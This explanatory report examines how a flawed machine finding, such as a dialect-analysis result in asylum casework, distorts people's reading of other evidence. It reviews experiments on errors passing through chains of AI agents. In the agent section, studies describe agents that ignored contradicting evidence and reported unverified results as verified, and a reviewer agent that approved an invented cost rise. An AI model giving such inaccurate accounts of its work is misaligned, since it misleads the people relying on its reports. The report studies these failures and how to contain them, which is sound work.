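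Another of the five studies assigned people a verdict, which strongly affected how they rated the evidence. Because people chose their own verdicts in the first Quest experiment, this study is better proof that a conclusion can influence how people rate evidence.

In the same series, when participants changed their preferred verdict, their ratings moved to match the new one, so re-rating need not be permanent. If the withdrawal of a machine finding changes an official's mind about the applicant, the card and the letter may regain their credibility without anyone reopening them. The danger is greater when the official still thinks the applicant is lying, because the other items now seem to be reason enough to think so.

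### Whether professionals do the same

Almost all of these participants were students or volunteers with nothing at stake. The most direct evidence against extending the results to professionals is Carbone's doctoral dissertation, *It Must Have Been Him* (2015). Carbone found coherence shifts in 306 mock jurors, and neither asking them to justify their decisions nor having them play devil's advocate reduced the shifts. But he observed none in practising public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer.

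Public defenders may be unusual because they have to imagine how the prosecution will use each item and argue for the client whatever they privately conclude. An asylum caseworker is closer to a juror, because both have to choose an outcome. Caseworkers also decide many similar claims and write reasons for them, which could make them more careful or merely more practised at giving reasons. Carbone's result with the jurors offers little support for the idea that writing reasons removes this effect.

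The materials also limit the conclusions. Researchers chose cases that could reasonably be decided either way, because an obvious case leaves little room for ratings to change. Many asylum files may be less balanced. Students also rated short statements, whereas an official has to judge documents, expert reports and a transcript that may run to 50 pages.

The ratings also can't be converted into likelihood ratios. In the first Quest experiment, the average rating moved by a little more than one point on an 11-point scale. That shift doesn't show whether a real official would treat a medical report as neutral or only mark it down slightly. The experiments support the direction of the effect in the hypothetical dialect case, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

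None of the experiments in this section tested asylum decision-makers. The closest any comes to testing working officials is a study of fingerprint examiners, which Cuellar and colleagues describe. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. Two years later Itiel Dror and colleagues chose five experienced examiners who knew of that mistake but had never seen the prints. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had earlier declared a match, but said they were the prints from the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide and one stood by the original answer.

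Five examiners are too few to establish how often this happens. But they were specialists looking at the same evidence twice, and the misleading story was about the case, not the print. Their task was closer than those in the Quest experiments to that of an official who rereads a letter after seeing a dialect result.

### How anchoring differs

Anchoring can look like a coherence shift from outside, because in both an early piece of information pulls the outcome towards itself. A risk score of 80 acts as an anchor if it leads an official to settle on 70 when the file supports 50, but the official's view of the medical report may stay the same. In a coherence shift, the official comes to see the report itself as weaker or stronger.

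*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested anchoring on 167 American federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a badly injured man and estimated his compensation. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly hopeless, and most judges rejected it. Yet the judges who had considered it awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among those who had not.

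In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The total was always 3 or 9 and stood for the number of months the prosecutor was demanding. Those who rolled 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 gave about five.

Both experiments asked judges for a number, but whether to believe an applicant is usually a yes-or-no question. The results therefore apply most directly to outputs such as an age estimate or a percentage from dialect software. They also do not show whether the anchor changed how the judges saw the injuries or the theft. *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* uses a single network model to explain both anchoring and coherence shifts, so the two may share a mechanism. However, someone who corrects an anchored estimate has one number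 to reconsider, whereas a coherence shift may have altered the reading of every document.

### When one examiner knows another's result

So far the error has affected only one person's judgment. Dror's theory of cascades and snowballs describes what happens when that person passes a conclusion on to others. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to forensic work, where the person who collected evidence at a crime scene may later analyse it in the laboratory, and examiners may learn each other's results.

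*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) extends this from forensic laboratories to the whole legal system. In its example, an eyewitness picks out a suspect. A DNA examiner who knows this has to interpret a mixed sample, which leaves room for judgment, and leans towards including the suspect. The court hears from both and treats their evidence as two separate reasons to convict. But the eyewitness's identification influenced the DNA result, so the court counts the identification twice. If a fingerprint examiner knows about both, the identification may also influence a third report.

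The court could not easily notice this, because the DNA report would mention only DNA. Similarly, a German refusal letter may cite an applicant's vague answers about street names without mentioning the dialect result that prompted the questions.

Dror uses the Swiss cheese model from accident research to explain why several checks may fail together. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an error gets through only if the holes line up. This seldom happens when the checkers work independently. When they share conclusions, the first person's mistake makes the second person more likely to make the same one. An Oregon court applied this reasoning in April 2024 when it refused to let prosecutors tell the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second had known what the first had found.

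Many of the individual steps in Dror's account have experimental support, but the article is theoretical and contains no new data. It does not measure how much bias accumulates over a complete case. Dror also argues that experience does not protect against bias and may even increase it, because experts rely more on expectation. Carbone's findings on public defenders are a reason to be cautious about applying that claim to every profession.

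Cuellar and colleagues turn the theory into algebra, starting with a definition of irrelevant information. Call the two fingerprints x and y, and let E stand for the claim that they came from the same person. Information I is irrelevant to the examiner's task if

P(x, y | E) = P(x, y | I, E)

and if the same holds when E is false. In words, once we know whether the prints share a source, I tells us nothing more about what they look like. A suspect's criminal record passes this test, and so does an eyewitness's opinion. The fact that someone left the print on a curved surface does not, because a curved surface changes the shape of the print.

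The definition also applies to an asylum file. If the claim is true, a wrong dialect result does not change how the applicant's scar looks, so a doctor examining the scar does not need the result. The official who decides the whole claim does need it, but as a separate piece of evidence with its own weight.

The model represents bias as a factor, δ, that multiplies the examiner's odds and equals 1 when there is no bias. If an examiner believes a trait is twice as common among guilty suspects as it really is, δ is 2 for any suspect with that trait. Cuellar and colleagues suggest an average δ of 1.7 for the fingerprint experiment, but they chose the values for illustration and did not measure them.

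In a bias snowball, the second examiner receives odds that are already biased and may add three more distortions: too much trust in the first examiner, a wrong reading of the background information, and a greater tendency to fill gaps in the evidence to match the earlier result. The model multiplies the three together. If each inflated the odds by 20%, together they would inflate them by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Two such examiners in a row would nearly triple the odds.

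That growth depends on every distortion being in the same direction. A second examiner who discounts the first result would have a factor below 1, which would shrink the error.

Cuellar and colleagues also model how examiners learn from experience. Their simulated examiner starts with a mistaken belief about how many guilty people have a criminal record, and corrects it by observing 100 convictions. If some of those convictions are wrong in a biased way, the correction takes much longer. Asylum officials are in a worse position because they seldom find out what happened to the people they refused. If they treat each refusal as a liar detected, their past errors will seem to confirm their expectations.

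### Whether people can drop a finding

Dror says that judges who rule evidence inadmissible are still influenced by it, whether or not they realise it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) ran the fullest test of this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, giving 265 American judges a series of invented cases. Only some of the judges saw information that the law required them to disregard.

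The judges had difficulty ignoring a settlement offer, a private conversation between lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a claimant's old criminal conviction, even when they themselves had ruled the information inadmissible. They did manage to ignore a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. They also disregarded the results of a search when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it. It may have helped that judges are familiar with both tasks and that clear legal rules govern them.

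Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that telling mock jurors to disregard evidence did not reliably remove its effect on their verdicts. The instruction seemed to work better when the judge explained the reason for it.

Inadmissible evidence can still be true, however. A settlement offer or an old conviction is usually real, so a judge who ignores it has to set aside something true. A person who learns that a dialect program was unreliable has a better reason to drop its result. Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested this difference with a recorded confession in a mock murder trial. Jurors largely disregarded the recording when the judge excluded it as too unclear to trust, but not when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. The experiment suggests that an authority withdrawing a machine finding should state that it was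 wrong and explain why. Only telling officials to stop relying on it would probably be less effective.

Even people who accept a correction can keep using the false information. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They read that oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard had caused the fire, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke. Participants relied on the false explanation much less when the correction came with a replacement, such as signs of arson.

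An asylum file often contains no replacement explanation. Withdrawing the dialect result does not explain why the applicant hesitated at interview or gave two dates for her arrest. The official may have taken both as signs of lying, and that remains the only explanation available unless someone suggests another, such as confusing questions. The appeal court in *Sun* had a better explanation for the applicant's pauses because the transcript contained the judge's mistaken questions about dates.

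These studies mostly measured verdicts or explanations. If a person's verdict stays the same after a correction, they could still be relying on the false fact, or they could have dropped it but no longer trust the other evidence. Repeating the correction might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

### Whether to see the AI's answer first

A caseworker can see a machine finding before reading the evidence or after forming a view of it. The order could matter a great deal if early evidence sets the direction in which a person's reading of later evidence shifts. A post by the Cultural Cognition Project argues that it does, and that when both sides have some strong evidence, the side whose evidence a person sees first may gain an arbitrary advantage.

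Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional reading first. The second group then agreed with the AI less often.

Forming a view first led participants to reject some of the AI's good advice as well as some of its bad advice. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Whether people should form a view before seeing the AI's answer depends on how often the tool is right and which mistakes do more harm. In asylum cases, where a wrongful refusal can lead to someone's death, a tool whose errors usually go against applicants would have to be very accurate to justify showing its answer first.

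In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, a task closer to a credibility assessment. Wrong advice from an AI system made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before making their own judgment. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore protected less against AI errors when that person had already seen the AI's answer. Neither experiment examined whether the advice changed how people read other documents, so the two are more direct evidence that it matters when people see AI advice than that one error affects how they read the rest of a case.

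People also have to recognise when the AI's answer repeats something they already know. If a program flags an applicant as inconsistent because two dates in the interview transcript conflict, and the caseworker has already noticed the conflict, the flag adds almost nothing. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this problem without AI. Participants estimated a number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same information. Many treated the reports as independent and so gave the repeated information too much weight, even though they had been told enough to work out the overlap.

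A caseworker usually knows less than those participants did. The Home Office's interview summaries do not show which transcript lines they are based on, so a caseworker who wanted to avoid counting the two dates twice would first have to find out where those dates came from.

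## Experiments on how errors travel through chains of AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model with a role and a set of instructions. Developers often link several agents so that each works on the previous one's output. For example, one might extract facts from documents, the next analyse them, a third write a report and a fourth review it. The point where one agent passes its text to the next is called a handoff. A caseworker who doubts an interview summary can check the transcript, but in many chains the later agents see only the previous agent's text. If the first agent gets a fact wrong, the others have nothing to compare it against.

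Errors are easier to trace through a chain of AI agents than through a caseworker's thoughts, because researchers can plant an error and read the output of every stage. However, most of the tasks in these experiments are less like asylum work than those in the experiments on people.

### From a false figure to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-agent chain to answer questions about company accounts. A "researcher" extracted figures from American companies' official filings, and an "analyst" calculated changes and ratios. A "writer" then turned these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a "reviewer" checked the prose for internal consistency. Only the researcher worked from the filings.

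One example concerns Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spends on making its products. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the analyst receives $71.2 billion and calculates an 8.3% rise on the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds that the numbers are consistent with each other and approves the report as sound analysis.

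An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. On the example's own numbers, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%, so the writer explained a rise that never happened. This is a snowball, because the writer added an error of its own. Someone who later corrected the $71.2 billion would also have to find and remove the percentage, the headwinds and the disruptions.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions. They raised or lowered dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each stage, they had GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's asylum tools, flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings. They also used a simple program to compare the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

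| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o caught | Errors the program caught | Errors at least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

By the end, 82 errors (23.7%) had escaped both checks. Most of the decline came in the steps that turned figures into calculations and calculations into prose. The reviewer made little difference either way.

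Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain makes errors invisible. But some of the decline in detection may occur because a writer with 500 words to fill leaves figures out, and neither check can catch a false figure that is no longer in the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final reports even though nothing had checked them. The detection rates do not separate errors hidden in the prose from errors left out of it.

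Stronger models catch more errors. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's text to four other models, whose detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. All four caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high is still believable. Today's best models would probably score higher, but without the source they too could catch only errors that look odd.

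### Checking at every handoff

A gate is a check on the text at a handoff, before the next agent uses it. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of their chain, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role.

| | No check | One check at the end | A gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
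| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could only detect errors, not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number in the report, and the 2.3-point difference from no check at all is negligible. The gates attached corrections and an instruction for the next agent to use them. Part of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% therefore comes from the experiment's design. A fairer comparison would have been a final check that sent the report back with the same corrections, which Singh and Pawar did not test.

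The gates also compared each figure with a reference list of correct numbers. No asylum office has a list of what really happened to an applicant, so a gate in casework could at best compare a statement with its source.

The lower quality score for the gated reports is weak evidence that they were worse. The evaluator scored internal consistency without knowing the true figures, so a fluent report built on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap in it. In 87 of 266 catches, the gate suppressed the false figure but the next agent left a gap instead of inserting the right one. The score is also noisy, since reports that went through the final check scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, even though the check changed nothing in them.

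Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors get past a series of gates. Their first gate missed 24.6% of the errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%, and multiplying the three gives the predicted share that survives:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and reformatting, since a gate may not recognise "$71.2 billion" after an agent rewrites it as "71.2B". That may be part of it, but the multiplication also assumes that the gates catch errors independently, and they mostly caught the same ones. The first gate caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, whereas independent gates would have caught 89.4%.

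A rough calculation using those overlapping catches comes closer. The gates missed 23.1% of the errors altogether. If these survived as often as errors did in the unchecked chain, 60.7% of them, or 14% of all errors, would reach the final report. A few errors that a gate caught but the next agent repeated could account for the rest.

The third gate's miss rate of 89.3% appears to count all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of the false figures were still in the writer's text when the gate checked it. The gate seems to have caught around 40% of those, so the miss rate may not support Singh and Pawar's view that errors are nearly impossible to recover once they are in prose.

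The advice to invest in the first gate is sensible, but the experiment does not show that one gate would be enough. After the first gate, 70.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked chain. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate. Agents evidently did not always stop using a false figure after being warned about it.

### Failures with the evidence in plain view

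*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly attempts to answer research questions. These agents often had what they needed, whereas Singh and Pawar's later agents had no source to consult. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the contradicting evidence in its input and did nothing about it. In 41 of these 60 runs, agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

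Noticing a problem did not help much either. Agents or their software responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop.

Wang and colleagues got these numbers by having Claude, a language model, annotate each run, and they have not yet measured how far human annotators would agree. In 88 of the runs, they could compare Claude's starting point for the error with the decisive step that people had previously marked. The two were within one step in 59% of runs, and Claude's was later in only 11. It was earlier in 37, but some of those cases arose because Wang and colleagues had told Claude to find the earliest fault that led to the failure.

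The sample also contains only failed runs. If an agent had spotted the contradiction and fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the study. The 88% reported by Wang and colleagues therefore applies only to failed runs and doesn't estimate how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general.

Some failures did not originate with an agent. One collection they used contained 58 runs of a single system, and in 26 of them a content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection blamed a different agent for 21 of those answers, usually the one that browsed the web. An official who receives a wrong machine finding could have just as much trouble tracing its source.

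### Whether early or late errors do more damage

Early errors seem likely to do more harm than late ones, because more steps build on them. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) supports this view. Barrak gave 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, code and school exams to chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result.

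Barrak writes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with the planner, but gives no percentage. The rule for assigning blame also favours this result, because any question that all three agents answered wrongly counted as the planner's failure, even though the other two might have answered it wrongly without the planner's error.

Barrak's totals suggest that many early errors were recoverable. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers as planner, but the finished chains gave 84, so the later agents must have repaired at least 129. They repaired far more when stronger models followed GPT-4o than when GPT-4o followed itself. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models, went first, it gave 58 wrong answers, and the finished chains gave 57. An early error seems to last if the later agents could not have answered the question themselves.

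Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, argue that late errors are worse than early ones. They took correct step-by-step solutions to school arithmetic problems, changed a number in one step and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, continue from there. In four-step problems, a wrong number in the second step lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, and one in the last step lowered it by 51.7. An error in the last step leaves the model no later step in which to correct it. In one example of an earlier error, the model wrote that 120 divided by 4 is 25, identified the mistake in the next step and still reached the right total.

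The explanation is plausible, but a second set of results in the paper's appendix hardly supports it. There, the drops for wrong numbers at the second, third and fourth steps are almost the same, at 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, so this is weak evidence about the effect of an error's position, and it concerns one small model doing arithmetic.

Longer chains can reduce errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three agents write about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third. Of the claims they followed between agents, 35.2% were false and the next agent corrected them, 21.3% were false and survived unchanged, and 7.3% got worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because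 the agents also cut or spoiled some true statements.

Part of that improvement probably comes from which model went last. The average scores for each position match the averages for particular models, which implies that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3, the best scorer of the three, always went third. But Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, better than its average of 0.418 when it went first. Some of the correction therefore appears to be real.

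Every agent in Barrak's and Jamshidi's chains could read the original question, but the later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain could not read the filings. That difference seems to explain more of the results than the position of the error does. The evidence is indirect, because nobody ran the same chain with and without access to the original material.

Wang's failed runs suggest that access to the evidence does not always protect the next agent from error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) isolates a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct the message it gets. Its answer still moves towards the sender's particular wrong answer. The message therefore seems to steer the agent towards that answer rather than merely confuse it, since confusion would produce scattered mistakes.

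Measuring how errors spread is harder when agents discuss each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. The model that judged their messages had counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as a new error. This scoring can make a chain whose agents warn each other about errors look worse than one whose agents don't.

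### Anchoring in recent models

Anchoring, the pull towards a first value, is among the human biases that newer models still show. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later for six biases, using just five items for each. The models showed anchoring in the same direction as people. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way from people's, but the evidence was firm for only one of those four.

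In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), leading models bargained over prices, and the final price closely followed the opening offer. An opening offer is a less arbitrary anchor than the loaded dice that German lawyers rolled before sentencing, because the other side can learn something from it about what the seller will accept.

Other results conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less anchored when they negotiated prices. It cites another in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when researchers told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

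If that second result holds for case files, telling a model to disregard a withdrawn dialect result would not be enough. An office can instead delete the result and run the model again with no memory of it, which it cannot do with a person. It would also have to identify and delete every summary or note that the result had influenced.

Confidence also affects anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, but remained susceptible to one when they were right but unsure. A careful model should be unsure whether to believe a stranger's account when there are few documents. However, the research tested numerical estimates, and the result may not extend to judgments about people.

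A second model may not help as a check if it sees the first model's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores compromise a model judge's independence. The Oregon court had the same objection to the second firearms examiner, who knew the first examiner's finding.

### What carries over to credibility

In the study closest to asylum work, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how well 21 models could classify credibility assessments in the Danish appeal board's decisions. All the models were small enough to run on a single powerful processor. They had to label each decision as containing a positive credibility assessment, a negative one or none. The five best models, each with its three best sets of instructions, then labelled 200 new decisions.

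These 15 combinations scored between 84.4% and 94.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing from the outcome of the appeal scored 53%. All 15 gave the right label for 144 decisions (72%), and a majority vote among them was right for 96%. A refugee-law expert reviewed the eight decisions that the majority got wrong and considered the mistake acceptable in four, understandable in two and unacceptable in two. Every combination made at least one unacceptable mistake.

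The combinations were accurate on average but had trouble with the difficult decisions. Whenever fewer than three-quarters of them found the right label, at least one human expert had also recorded medium or low confidence. More than half of the majority vote's mistakes confused a positive assessment with a negative one. If a program made that mistake while collecting past decisions for another agent, and passed on only the label, the second agent would wrongly conclude that the board had disbelieved someone it had believed.

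But the models in this study read finished decisions, in which the board had already given its reasons, and never judged an applicant themselves. Recognising that a board disbelieved someone is much easier than working out whether it should have. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also planted no errors, so their results don't show how a wrong finding would affect how a model assesses the other evidence.

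The planted-error experiments have a related gap. Singh and Pawar checked whether a false figure was still in the report. If agents handling an asylum file passed on a false dialect result unchanged, the same method would count one surviving error. It would miss whether that error had led the agents to give less weight to the medical report or the cousin's letter, because they could do so and still describe both accurately.

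The rates from these experiments do not transfer to asylum offices either, partly because much of an applicant's account cannot be checked against any record. British caseworkers can still read the transcript, just as Barrak's later agents could still read the question. The caseworkers therefore have a better chance of catching an error than Singh and Pawar's analyst had, but Wang's runs are a reason not to rely on it.

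Contamination would be simple to test directly in models. Researchers could give a model an invented asylum file and have it rate the card, the scar and the letter, then repeat this in a fresh session with a false dialect result added. In a third session, they could add the result, withdraw it and then ask for the same ratings. Any difference between the first and third sets would measure the effect that remained after the withdrawal. The comparison would be cleaner than it can be with people, because a model in a fresh session has no earlier ratings to remember, whereas Holyoak and Simon's students misremembered theirs.

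## Ways to keep an uncertain finding from spreading

An office can control what its officials see, when they see it and what they write down, although it cannot make them forget a false finding. Isolation means any arrangement that keeps an uncertain finding from affecting evidence and steps it does not bear on.

The table compares eight such designs using the invented dialect case. Weighing the dialect result properly left the applicant's claim 76% likely to be true, and each way of mishandling the result gave a lower figure. The table shows which of these lower figures each design would prevent if everyone followed it.

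| Design | Wrong results it would prevent | Closest real use or test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the evidence before seeing the finding | 15% (other items read down) and 50% (finding withdrawn, items still neutral) | Fingerprint examination at the FBI |
| Separate the roles | Part of the fall to 15% | Forensic laboratories |
| Label the finding with its error rate | 0% (treated as infallible) and 36% (counted twice) | Experiments on unreliable evidence |
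| Check it against the source at the first handoff | 0%, if a summary overstated the result | Chains of AI agents |
| Record what each conclusion rests on | 36% and 50% | Simulated software tasks |
| Decide with and without the finding | Reveals the 15% and avoids the 50% | Blind second examinations of firearms |
| Tell the person first | None directly, but may correct the 76% | British child benefit checks |
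| Require corroboration | 0% and 15% | German rule on dialect results |

### Reading the evidence before the finding

Sequential unmasking controls the order in which a person sees evidence. A fingerprint examiner, for example, describes the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's, so that the examiner cannot read details from the suspect's print into a smudged one. According to Dror, who helped to develop the method, the FBI moved towards it partly because of the Mayfield error.

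An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work. The expert starts with the raw evidence, then adds other information, beginning with whatever is most relevant, most objective and least likely to push towards a conclusion. In Bond Solon's interview *Cognitive bias in forensic science*, Dror says the expert should form a first impression without any context, "even if relevant". The expert can still receive relevant context later.

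In the dialect case, the official would read the description of local events, the membership card, the medical report and the cousin's letter, and record a rating and a reason for each before opening the dialect result. The official could still change a rating afterwards, but a log would keep the old one, and the change would need a reason that refers to the document. The official could write "The card has the wrong stamp" but not "She is probably lying", because the dialect result already accounts for that suspicion.

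The log also helps if someone withdraws the result. The original ratings are on file, and restoring them returns the claim to 95%. The official does not have to remember how convincing the medical report seemed at first, which the students Holyoak and Simon studied could not do reliably.

Interviews need the same order. German interviewers have the dialect result before they start, so it can shape their questions. If they first asked open questions about the applicant's home and looked at the result only near the end, it would not have influenced at least some of the answers.

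Experimental evidence directly supports hiding a machine's score at first. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with candidates' faces, each shown with a random similarity score. Participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the offender. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants in this task identified one of them as the offender. The scores may not have caused all of those mistakes, since people also misidentify strangers without a machine's help.

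*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues identify weaknesses in this research, including small samples, artificial tasks and missing details about randomisation. Dror's study of five fingerprint examiners had no control group. The research provides good evidence that context can change expert judgments, but weaker evidence of how often it does so in daily work.

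CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, offers laboratories a worksheet for the method in *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025). An analyst names a piece of information and its source, rates the information's biasing power, objectivity and relevance from 1 to 5, and notes how to limit any harm. Relevance depends on the task, so a dialect result might score 1 for a doctor examining a scar and 5 for the official deciding where the applicant comes from. CSAFE says the method can improve decisions but gives no results from a trial in real cases.

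Deciding what order to examine evidence in is harder with testimony than with fingerprints. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would approach an invented child abuse case. The file held a recording of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen said they would read the transcript and then watch the recording, and 16 said they would do the reverse. Both groups would leave the suspect's statement until last.

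Otgaar and colleagues favour starting with the recording because it is the original evidence. Some of the psychologists worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. British asylum officials are not allowed to judge credibility by demeanour, which is a reason for them to start with the transcript. However, an official who conducted the interview has already seen the applicant.

Recording a view early can also entrench a mistake. Otgaar and colleagues mention an experiment in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. Asking officials to rate each document, but not to give a provisional verdict, should reduce this risk. It would not stop their view of one document from influencing their view of another.

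### Relevant information and patterns of deceit

Forensic scientists disagree about whether to withhold some relevant information from experts. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who hears the DNA result. The examiner will be right more often, because DNA analysis is generally more reliable. A minority therefore want examiners to use such information, but most do not, because of the risk of double counting.

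The same conflict can arise in the dialect case. Suppose the doctor hears about the dialect result and allows for it. The scar alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, but the doctor's opinion now has a ratio of 0.53 (3 × 0.176). This opinion is a better guide to whether the applicant is truthful than one based on the scar alone, because it uses more evidence. But the official does not know that the doctor has already allowed for the dialect result, and counts it again. The claim's probability falls from 76% to 36%, just as it would if a case summary had repeated the result.

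The usual test, which Cuellar and colleagues express in algebra, lets experts use only information that changes how probable their evidence is, given the hypothesis. Gebharter and Sikorski support the test's aim but argue that probabilities alone cannot capture it. Whether the test prevents double counting also depends on how the facts cause one another and whether the court knows those causal links.

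For example, a doctor may use a prison record that dates a beating, because the date affects how the scar should look. But an official who treats the record and the doctor's opinion as fully independent could count part of the record twice. The doctor's report should therefore list what the doctor knew.

The official who decides the whole claim has to combine the evidence, so permanently hiding a relevant finding would make that decision less accurate. Sequential unmasking hides the finding only temporarily, but even this has a drawback. The veterinary radiologists who formed a view before seeing the AI's findings rejected some of its good advice.

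An official who rates each item separately may also miss deceptions that show only when documents are compared. Suppose the card and the letter look ordinary on their own but misspell the same district in the same way, which suggests that one person wrote both. The official should look for such patterns after rating the items, and record the match as a new reason for changing the ratings. If both documents then count for nothing, the claim falls to 51% with the dialect result included. This reduction is legitimate because the reason for it is in the documents themselves. If someone later withdrew the dialect result, the doubt about the card and the letter would rightly remain, and the claim would rise to 86%.

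### Giving the finding and the evidence to different people

Separating roles keeps some people from seeing the finding. Dror recommends that police, laboratories and prosecutors work independently, and that laboratory staff do not compare fingerprints they collected at a crime scene. He also recommends that one judge rule on whether evidence is admissible and another hear the case, since a judge who excludes evidence has already seen it.

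Curley and colleagues describe a study of DNA from a gang rape. The original examiners concluded they could not exclude a suspect whom another assailant had accused. Seventeen new examiners received the same DNA evidence but were not told about the accusation. Twelve excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the accusation may explain the difference, but examiners also disagree about mixed DNA for other reasons. In a separate exercise with mock crimes, interpretations varied significantly among 108 laboratories.

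In an asylum office, a language specialist could check the recording and the program's output without reading the rest of the file. The official who judges credibility would receive the specialist's report but take no part in the check. An official who already thought the applicant was dishonest could not then use that impression to dismiss problems with the recording.

A doctor who does not know the dialect result can also assess the scar independently. If the official accepts the doctor's ratio of 3 but discounts the other three items to neutral, the claim's probability is 35% instead of 15%. Role separation helps only with evidence that a separate specialist assesses, because the official still reads the card and the letter with the dialect result in mind.

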